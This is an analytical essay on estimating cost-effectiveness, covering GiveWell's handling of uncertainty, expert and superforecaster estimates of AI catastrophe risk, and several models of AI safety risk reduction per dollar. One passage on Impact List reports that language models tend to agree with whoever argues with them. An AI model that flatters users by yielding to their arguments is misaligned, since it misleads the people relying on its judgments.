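GiveWell's defence also has a weakness, because it works only if the inputs are right on average. If they are, and their errors are independent, multiplying them gives the right expected benefit and no further discount is needed. But GiveWell had not adjusted the insecticide and rotavirus figures to make them right on average. In the vitamin A model, it had discounted the trial results, but the errors that mattered most were in the deficiency rate and in the guess that only 5% of children would get supplements anyway.

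GiveWell made a similar mistake with nets. It had assumed that 5% to 10% of children would have nets without its campaigns and later raised this to 25% to 30%, which cut the estimated value by 20% to 25%. In both cases it had overestimated how much difference its money made. If such errors tend to go the same way, they won't cancel out across a portfolio. But GiveWell has also made an error in the other direction. It had expected vaccination rates in Nigeria to rise faster without New Incentives than newer data suggest, and correcting this raised that program's estimated value by 8% to 20%.

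The size of a discount can also be arbitrary. For water treatment, GiveWell set a "plausibility cap", the largest effect on deaths that it found believable, and used the cap whenever the trials gave a higher figure. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) describes this rule and compares it with shrinkage, a formal statistical approach. A cap leaves an estimate just below it unchanged, however noisy the evidence, and reduces every estimate above it to the same figure. Shrinkage would account for the noise in both cases.

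GiveWell accepts that it can't prove its method is better than Haber's, because that would require comparing both with true values, which it rarely observes. The lookbacks provide a partial test. The initial estimates were 24x for Helen Keller, 11x for New Incentives and 7x for the dispensers, but New Incentives clearly turned out to be the best. If all three estimates had been equally uncertain, the percentile rule would have kept the original order. It would have ranked New Incentives first only if analysts in 2021 had given the vitamin A estimate a much wider range. They might have done so if asked how sure they were of the 5% guess, which is the best argument for Haber's proposal to write the ranges down.

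### Errors in the structure of a model

Neither method deals with structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model includes the right things and connects them correctly. A simulation varies only the inputs the analyst chose to include. If the model leaves out an important benefit or harm, every run does too, so the range of results can be narrow and still wrong.

Several of the revisions above changed the model's structure. Adding long-term effects to the corrected deworming spreadsheet lowered the cost per DALY from $326 to $138, a larger change than most input ranges would produce. GiveWell's assumption that higher incomes last for 40 years was also structural. In 2024 GiveWell added the possibility that ending cash incentives for vaccination might leave parents less willing to vaccinate their children without payment. This lowered the estimate for new states by 11% to 30%,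 though GiveWell calls the evidence limited.

GiveWell's main response is to look outside the model by consulting experts, considering a charity's record and checking whether the reasons for funding a program make sense without the numbers. If one program comes out at 20x and another at 10x and the gap seems wrong, GiveWell's researchers find the inputs responsible and change them if they no longer look plausible, rather than simply lowering the first figure to 15x.

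Revising an estimate because it feels wrong can catch real mistakes, as with the roundworm figures. But a researcher who keeps adjusting inputs until the answer feels right is shrinking the estimate toward a prior that nobody has written down, with no record of how much weight it had. Experts' intuitions about AI safety vary widely, so two careful teams could follow the same procedure and reach very different estimates.

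### What GiveWell has changed since 2023

In 2023, GiveWell promised to routinely show ranges for important inputs and, in some cases, to simulate the final figure. Its grant page *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* gives ranges for inputs but a single figure, 11x, for the overall rating. Uncertainty about other funders, for example, would move that rating between 10x and 14x.

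Varying one input at a time makes the total uncertainty look too small. In its September 2025 review of the water dispensers, GiveWell got a rating of 4x to 6x when it varied chlorine's effect on child deaths, and 5x to 6x when it varied the death rate. The later survey implied a figure below both ranges because neither range included uncertainty about the number of users.

Checking inputs against more than one source has had a clearer effect on grants. In 2023, GiveWell had staff look for flaws in its models of its four top charities. GiveWell roughly estimates in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that the exercise led to about $37 million in 2024 grants that it would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have made, out of a total of about $340 million. Most of the change came from comparing several estimates of how many people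 die from each disease. GiveWell found that its usual source greatly understated malaria in Chad, and it directed more than $29 million to malaria programs there. It also decided not to renew a net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria, where the same kind of check showed that it had overestimated malaria.

GiveWell now applies something close to shrinkage to one of its noisiest sources, a household survey of child deaths in Nigeria. It starts from the average for a group of about six states and then adjusts for each state's typical difference from that average across three surveys. GiveWell does not do this for state-level figures from the United Nations or from its own usual source, because it believes their models already smooth out the noise, though it isn't sure how.

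GiveWell's staff also talk about the final numbers differently. At the 2026 webinar, program director Alex Cohen said it was easy to treat an 8x rating as precise when the funding bar is 10x, and forget the "huge error bands" around it. Cohen recalled that New Incentives was close to the bar when GiveWell first considered it, so a slightly lower estimate might have led GiveWell to pass up one of its best grants.

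GiveWell has begun to rely less on detailed models for work whose effects are hard to trace. Adam Salisbury reviewed five grants that supported government health programs and found that officials' priorities often changed in ways no model had predicted. When considering a grant to help India's government expand a welfare program, Salisbury chose to spend less time on a cost-effectiveness model and more on interviewing officials and tracing each step between the grant and its intended result.

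## Surveys and forecasts that supply the probabilities

GiveWell corrected its estimate for the water dispensers after a survey counted the people using them. Nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe that way, so modelers usually take it from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments. Two common sources, from 2022 and 2023, give averages ranging from 0.38% to 19%, depending on who answered, how the question was worded and which average the modeler picks.

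### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had strong records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, participants refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

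The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median among 29 AI experts was 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among the experts.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%. If skill at this task carries over to forecasting real events, the lower numbers deserve more weight. But superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whose views they may already have known.

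The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

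Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among existential risks.

### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. The survey's most quoted result, a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, comes from a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three other questions asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

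| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such AI exists | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. Each direct question went to a different random group of respondents, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording probably changed the answers.

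Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Experts who have already thought about AI risk are probably less suggestible, but even if wording changed their estimates by a factor a thousand times smaller, that factor would still be several hundred.

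The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the second question, about three times the researchers' mean. Prominent individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

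### An eightfold gap in value per dollar

An eightfold gap in the probability of catastrophe produces an eightfold gap in value per dollar. The hypothetical $4 million program from the first section removes 0.5% of the risk, and 40% of that reduction would not have happened without the program. Only the probability changes in this table.

| Source of the probability | Probability | Basis points per $1 million | Cost per basis point |
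|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.019 | $53 million |
| Tournament AI experts, median | 3% | 0.15 | $6.7 million |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 0.25 | $4 million |
| AI researchers, mean, long-run question | 9% | 0.45 | $2.2 million |
| AI researchers, mean, future AI advances | 16.2% | 0.81 | $1.2 million |

A funder willing to pay up to $20 million per basis point would reject the program if it used the superforecasters' figure and accept it if it used any of the others. The choice of figure would not change the ranking of AI safety projects, because they would all share any error in it.

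Some of the spread comes from different definitions. The tournament counted only near-total extinction by 2100, while the researchers' answers also cover permanent disempowerment, and most versions of their question had no deadline. The tournament's definition is too narrow for a modeler who wants the chance of existential catastrophe, so the modeler has to guess how much to add to its estimate.

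Copying errors can be just as large. The 2026 post on the value of an AI safety career used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group later pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, 33 times as high.

### Whether discussion or time narrowed the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question.

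Some related disagreements have narrowed over time. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts, made nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

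In the next round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about harm. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a higher probability on this question, 70%.

The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. That fivefold difference is nearly as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters on the similar question in 2022. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster figures for this question, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the groups has closed. Neither round updates the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

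In the researcher survey, estimates of extinction risk barely changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances cause extinction stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024 but lists its results as forthcoming.

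Some recent figures look much higher because they are based on a looser definition of catastrophe. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarizes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe within five years. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, so a modeler can't use that 10% as a chance of extinction.

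Even the institute once reported a predicted share of panelists as a probability. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would later judge that AI progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

### Accuracy without a track record

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

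That gives little reason to trust the experts on extinction as well. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

Faster progress suggests that the superforecasters' 0.38% is out of date by their own reasoning. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of it.

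The researchers' mean of 16.2% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and surveying more researchers would reduce that error. But if respondents share the same mistakes, a larger sample would not bring their average closer to the true risk. The underlying difficulty, according to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), is that forecasters learn slowly, if at all, whether they were right. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* adds that nobody has good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions.

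### Pooling the answers

A model needs a single probability, so someone has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of these answers divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The last two columns show the effect of changing one answer at a time.

| Method | Pooled probability | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% | If the highest answer were 99% |
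|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.7% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean is about nine times the geometric mean, so the choice of mean can matter as much as the choice between superforecasters and experts. The most worried expert's answer accounts for nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to tiny answers, and a single zero makes it zero.

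A funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right probability should use the arithmetic mean, because an expected value is an average over possibilities. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five experts are making noisy estimates of the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median protects against careless or extreme answers. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but only on short-range questions.

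Averaging each input separately before multiplying can also mislead, so it is safer to calculate the result for each view and then average the results. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two views. On the first, the risk is 1% and a large research effort would remove 10% of it. On the second, the risk is 50%, but the problem is so hard that the same effort would remove only 1% of it. The effort would therefore reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points on the first view and 0.5 on the second, an average of 0.3. Multiplying the average risk (25.5%) by the average share removed (5.5%) gives 1.4 percentage points instead.

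### Risk removed per doubling of research

The share of risk that research removes has even less evidence behind it. Some models assume that each doubling of research effort removes a fixed fraction f of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at p, then after d doublings it is

p × (1 − f)^d

A 1% increase in research is about 0.0144 doublings. If the total risk is 3%, that increase would avert 0.22 basis points of risk when f is 5% and 0.45 when f is 10%.

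The range of 5% to 10% was suggested by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2026 career post uses 5% by default, and its author admits that nobody has measured the figure. Surveys haven't measured it either. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, but that doesn't show how much risk they think the research removes.

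One way to test the assumption is to extend it to ten doublings, which would make the total research effort about a thousand times larger. That would leave 60% of the original risk if f is 5%, or 35% if f is 10%. People who think the problem is solvable may find this too pessimistic, and those who think current research won't apply to future systems may find it too optimistic. Neither group has data to settle the matter.

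The post applies the figure to a doubling of cumulative research, but its author's comments refer to a doubling of staff, and the difference matters. If a field of 1,000 people has done 5,000 person-years of research, hiring another 1,000 doubles the staff at once, but the larger field would take two and a half years to double the cumulative research.

### How many dollars for a basis point

In November 2021, a forum user named Linch asked directly how much money effective altruists should be willing to spend on a 0.01% (one basis point) cut in existential risk, without working through the chain of factors. These are some of the answers to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021).

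| Respondent | Dollars per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $100 million | Intuition about what well-directed money can buy |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | Another person's guess that one fund is 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants |
| Linch | $100 million to $300 million | A project that funders had come to see as worthwhile |
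| Simon Skade | $154 million | A guess at how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion |
| Khorton | About $3.5 billion | $5,000 for each life saved among people alive today |
| NunoSempere | $70 billion to $100 trillion | The discounted value of the whole future |

The highest answer is four million times the lowest, largely because respondents answered different questions. Khorton and NunoSempere estimated what a basis point is worth, while Stein-Perlman and Skade estimated what one would cost at the current margin. Someone can consistently value a basis point at $100 trillion and refuse to pay more than $100 million for it, because the price of something can be far below its value.

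The answers near $100 million are also weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. Kiely called the calculation a "wrong method" because it worked backwards from someone else's conclusion. Stein-Perlman first thought of $50 million for well-directed funding, then halved it after considering how losing that much money would affect the field.

In 2022, Linch added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and that relying on them for large decisions could cause an information cascade, in which people repeat one another's guesses as if they were independent evidence. The charity evaluator SoGive quoted this warning in *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* but still proposed the commenters' median, about $1 billion (£750 million) per basis point, as a tentative threshold for recommending charities.

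*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* used a similar median, equivalent to about $460 million per basis point, as the amount of risk that a dollar actually removes. But the median came from funding bars, which are thresholds for how much a project should achieve to be funded, and nobody had measured whether any project met them.

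## Models of AI risk reduction per dollar

A few published models estimate what AI safety work achieves, in basis points of risk averted or lives saved, rather than only setting a funding bar. Each depends on a guess about how much the work reduces risk. When converted to the same unit, their results differ by a factor of several million.

### Three costs from one model

NunoSempere posted a model of technical AI safety research on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July 2026, but the work is older. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned it "a few years ago". It mentions Mistral, an AI company founded in 2023, so NunoSempere must have written or revised it in that year or later.

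The model takes the guess described earlier, that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and compares that reduction with what the community has cost. The published results follow.

| | Cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $93.8 billion | 0.1358 |
| Median | $26.7 million | 0.0374 |
| Standard deviation | $70.4 trillion | 0.382 |

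The two medians agree, but the two means don't. Inverting 0.1358 gives $7.4 million per basis point, nearly 13,000 times less than $93.8 billion.

The $93.8 billion is a mean of ratios, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. If every input had a lognormal distribution, the mean cost would be about $390 million per basis point.

The rest of the gap comes from the choice of distribution. NunoSempere's notes recommend modelling probabilities with a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1, and most other quantities with a lognormal. If the beta distribution has 90% of its probability between 0.01% and 2%, and the other inputs are lognormal, the mean value per dollar is 0.135 basis points per $1 million. That almost exactly matches the published figure, so the model very probably works this way.

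If x is the reduction in risk, the density of that beta distribution is proportional to x^(−0.3) close to zero. Averaging 1/x means finding the area under x^(−1.3), and that area is infinite near zero. The model's true mean cost per basis point is therefore infinite, and $93.8 billion is only the average of the values the computer drew.

The standard deviation is 750 times the mean, which supports the same conclusion. With n draws, the squares of each draw's share of the total add up to (1 + 750²) ÷ n, and the largest share must be at least as big as that sum. If the program made a million draws, a single draw therefore supplied at least 56% of the average. Making ten times as many draws would typically raise the average by a factor of about 2.7, and the average would never settle as more draws were added.

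Value per dollar is much less sensitive to this choice. Switching every input to a lognormal lowers its mean only from 0.136 to 0.119 basis points per $1 million. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes an older model of existential risk in general, in which swapping beta and lognormal distributions or adjusting their spread changes the mean cost per year of life by a factor of about two. An analyst used to changes of that size might not expect that the same swap could make a mean infinite.

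NunoSempere also proposed two thresholds for comparison. Funders should be eager to support anything below the ambitious threshold of $5.4 million per basis point, which is roughly what the existential risk community would pay if spending all its money brought the risk to zero. They should reject anything above the looser threshold of about $3 billion per basis point, which is based on an imaginary project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. At $7.4 million per basis point, technical safety research nearly meets the ambitious threshold, but at $93.8 billion it costs about 30 times the looser one.

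The $7.4 million figure is right for a donor who gives a fixed sum and accepts the model's assumptions. One doubtful assumption is that the community's achievement is unrelated to its size, so a field of 300 people averts as much risk, on average, as a field of 10,000. This makes each dollar look very effective when the field is small. If achievement grew in proportion to spending, the right figure would be the mean total spending divided by the mean risk reduction, or about $26 million per basis point.

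SoGive's editor questioned all four inputs. The editor thought the community may have reduced risk by more than 2%, may be smaller than NunoSempere assumed, and may have worked for fewer years, all of which would lower the estimated cost of reducing risk. The editor also thought each person might cost more, which would raise the estimate.

The model estimates the average value of the dollars spent so far, but a donor needs to know the value of the next one. NunoSempere answers that donors can fund programs such as MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors and selects them carefully enough that its results should be at least average. This may be true of MATS, but NunoSempere acknowledges that the threshold will move if another large donor pays for all the promising research first.

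### A career measured in donations

The 2026 career calculator estimates how much a new graduate would have to give to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as a few years of AI safety research. These are its main defaults.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed per doubling of research | 5% |
| Graduate's output | 1.7 researcher-years, in a field with about 15,000 |
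| Share that would not have happened anyway | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 |

The graduate's output is small because the calculator assumes that the career ends after 3.6 years, when AGI arrives, and that junior researchers produce less than average. Most of the 90 billion people are future people. The author assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. The author then halves that number, to allow for the possibility that humanity could recover from an AI catastrophe, and adds the people alive today to get about 90 billion.

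By this estimate, the career is worth $13.6 million in donations. The author then discounts donations to 74% of face value, because AGI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years.

As the section on surveys described, the 0.75% probability should have been 25%. The benefit of the research is proportional to this probability, so the correction multiplies the estimated benefit by 33.

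| | With 0.75% | With 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the career | $13.6 million | About $450 million |
| Equivalent donations per year | $5.1 million | About $170 million |

The discount on donations also depends on the probability of catastrophe, but changes only slightly with it. The author added a correction in May 2026 without changing the calculations, and now endorses them only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. That description is fair, since a 0.75% probability is about twice the superforecasters' median and a quarter of the tournament experts' median. The conclusion of the author's own comparison also still holds despite the mistake, because hardly any graduate could donate $5.1 million a year, let alone $170 million. But the mistake would matter a great deal to a funder comparing AI safety with another cause.

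Several commenters objected to the comparison itself. Someone convinced by the calculator could donate to AI safety instead of GiveWell's charities, and $100,000 would then pay another researcher's salary.

Another, smaller problem is that the calculator's published value is twice what its defaults produce. Multiplying the defaults in the table gives about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million at $4,000 per life. The post doesn't explain the difference, and its author warns that other numbers are probably wrong as well.

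### Microdooms

The microdooms post offers three models, which its author calls extremely naive. All of them assume that the risk from AI is above 20%.

The first has diminishing returns. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and its published result fits the formula

reduction = 20% × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

where n is the number of people in the field. With 350 people, one more averts about 50 microdooms, or half a basis point. With 1,100 people, the career post's count for 2025, one more averts about 16. Under this formula each doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, and the doubling from one person to two removes as much as any other.

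The career calculator originally assumed that each doubling removes 5% of a 0.75% risk, or about 0.04 percentage points. With the corrected probability, a doubling removes 1.25 points, nearly the same as in the microdooms model. This agreement doesn't support either figure, because one comes from a forum commenter's suggestion and the other from an assumed 20-point reduction.

The second model assumes that the 350 people in the field have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them produced 90% of that reduction. The mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is only 31, and someone at the 90th percentile, with 269, is still below the mean. A funder who can't tell in advance which researchers will be exceptional should use the mean.

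The third model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 reduces risk by 10 percentage points, and divides that reduction evenly among the people added, which gives about 10 microdooms per person. The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom whichever model is right. That minimum depends on the assumptions the models share. The career calculator's published result implies only about 0.04 microdooms per career.

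### Impact List's cost per life

Impact List is a website that ranks 73 philanthropists by how many lives their donations have saved. Its creator announced it on the forum in 2026 in *Introducing Impact List*. The site sorts donations into 28 cause areas and gives each area a cost per life saved, counting 80 QALYs as one life.

For AI safety, the site starts from the cost of changing the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. A commenter cites this cost as $1.2 million, or $120 million per basis point. That is about $145 per life if we count only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today and assume that a catastrophe would kill them all.

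The site lets users change the time horizon, discount rate and population growth. Its long-range settings cover 10 billion years and let the population grow to a million times its present size. Without discounting, these settings would reduce the cost to about a trillionth of a dollar per life, even though the assumed effect of money on AI risk stays the same. SoGive found a similar range in *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, which equates one basis point with between 8 × 10^5 and 5 × 10^51 lives. A cost per life for AI safety therefore means little without the number of future people it counts.

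The creator relied heavily on language models, which mostly synthesized existing analyses by effective altruists. The commenter who cited the $1.2 million figure noted that it agreed well with the median of $2.5 million in published papers on the same question. That agreement is weak confirmation if the models drew on the same literature. The creator also hesitated to let the models process users' feedback automatically, because language models tend to agree with whoever argues with them.

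### Jones's national budget

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question: what share of its income should a country spend on reducing AI risk? In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, sets out, the risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 25 basis points. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so each basis point would cost about $1.2 trillion.

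The first dollars spent are only slightly more cost-effective, at about $830 billion per basis point. At that rate, the AI safety community would have averted about a thousandth of a basis point with the roughly $800 million that NunoSempere's middle inputs imply it has spent, whereas NunoSempere guessed 1 to 200 basis points. Jones's curve is meant for spending on a national scale, so a funder shouldn't use it to judge a small grant.

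Jones has no data on effectiveness, so the paper relies on 10 million simulations. Each one assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate some share of the removable risk, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 99%. The size of the risk, the share that is removable, the value of a life and the number of years until the danger arrives are also drawn at random. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP per year. It is zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

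The zeros are cases in which the work reduces risk by too little to justify its cost, since Jones assumes the work never increases risk. The uniform distribution is also optimistic because it gives only about a 10% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable risk, and a 1% chance that it would remove less than a hundredth. Someone whose uncertainty about effectiveness spans orders of magnitude would give those cases much more weight.

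The 8.1% is also an average of what would be best in each run if the government knew that run's inputs. A real government doesn't know them and has to choose one budget, so it should pick the one with the highest expected welfare across all the runs, which can differ from that average.

The main case also seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version. Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With GDP at $85,000 per person, the program costs each person about $134,000. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, removing a 0.33% chance of death is worth only $33,000. The model appears to include the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but subtract only one year of spending from people's welfare. Subtracting all ten years would make the best level of spending zero in the main case. Some spending would still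 be worthwhile if the risk were 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers.

### The results in one unit

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a tool for comparing the cost-effectiveness of different causes. According to NunoSempere, its default settings for existential risk include a project that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and reduces the risk by 0.6%. Since 0.6% is 60 basis points, that works out to $133 million to $333 million per basis point. NunoSempere gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which is about 80 times too low.

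The table below converts all the models' estimates to dollars per basis point. For the models that measure careers, the conversion assumes a researcher costs $100,000 a year, for 3.6 years in the career calculator and five years in the microdooms models.

| Model | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Microdooms, average person in the unequal field | $175,000 |
| Microdooms, diminishing returns | $1 million |
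| Microdooms, even growth | $5 million |
| NunoSempere, from mean value per dollar | $7.4 million |
| Career calculator, with 25% | $29 million |
| Impact List | $120 million |
| Rethink Priorities, large project | $133 million to $333 million |
| Career calculator, with 0.75% | $950 million |
| Jones, main case | $1.2 trillion |

The highest cost is nearly seven million times the lowest. Without Jones, whose model concerns a whole country's budget, the ratio is still about 5,000. A funder willing to pay $20 million per basis point would accept AI safety work based on the first four rows and reject it based on the others.

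The rows are only roughly comparable. The microdooms models assume a risk above 20% and Jones assumes 1%, so part of the spread reflects disagreement about the danger rather than the research. Some rows give the risk reduction from the average dollar spent, and others from the next dollar. The salary figure leaves out offices, managers and computing, which can cost more than the researcher. These differences could account for a factor of ten or a hundred. Most of the remaining spread comes from the share of the risk that the work removes, which every author had to guess.

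### When the work might do harm

Most of these models assume that AI safety work can't increase the risk, but many people who worry about AI disagree. A commenter on the career post argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that made chatbots far more useful. The commenter also suspected that work on today's models draws people away from the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones.

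Another commenter thought that even useless research does harm, because it distracts people and encourages false hope. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that past efforts had done more good than harm, apart from bringing people into the field.

One reply to these objections is that companies would probably have found similar methods before long anyway, because they have strong commercial reasons to make their models useful. Estimates should therefore discount the harm for what would have happened anyway, just as they discount the benefit. NunoSempere suggests that donors could also restrict themselves to research that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability, which studies how models work internally. They could instead accept that acting carries some chance of harm, or argue that AI already gets so much attention that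 safety work can't attract much more.

The argument about attention answers the worry that warnings about AI advertise its power, but not the worry that safety research improves AI products. With such research, the same success may produce both the benefit and the harm, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is useful for safety and also makes the model easier to sell.

Rethink Priorities' tool is the only one of these models that includes a chance of harm. According to a commenter on the career post, its default for a small project on AI misalignment is a 96.4% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being positive. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

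With these probabilities, the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the effect are all zero. An analyst reporting the usual 90% range would write "0 to 0", omitting both the benefit and the danger.

Whether the project is worth funding depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose it costs $10 million and reduces risk by 10 basis points if it helps. The table shows results for different amounts of harm if it backfires. The last column gives the average cost per basis point across only the outcomes in which the project changes the risk, because the ratio is undefined when the risk stays the same.

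| Basis points added if it backfires | Expected basis points averted per $1 million | Cost ÷ expected effect | Expected net benefit at $100 million per basis point | Average cost per basis point, if any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | $41 million | $14 million | −$2.3 million |
| 5 | 0.020 | $51 million | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| 10 | 0.014 | $69 million | $4 million | $0.4 million |
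| 20 | 0.004 | $278 million | −$6 million | $0.55 million |
| 30 | −0.007 | −$139 million | −$17 million | $0.6 million |

Expected value per dollar and expected net benefit both fall steadily as the possible harm grows. Dividing cost by expected effect works only when the expected effect is clearly positive. Someone looking for the lowest cost could mistake the −$139 million in the last row for the best result. If the interval for the effect includes zero, the interval for the cost per basis point is unbounded.

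The average cost per basis point is useless here. The project in the last row increases the risk on balance, but it appears to avert a basis point for $600,000. This is because the most harmful outcomes have the negative costs closest to zero, so they lower the average less than mildly harmful outcomes of the same probability.

Impact List has a version of this problem, since its creator gives donations that advance AI capabilities a negative cost per life saved. This doesn't affect the ranking if the site adds up lives saved and lost before comparing donors, as its design suggests it does.

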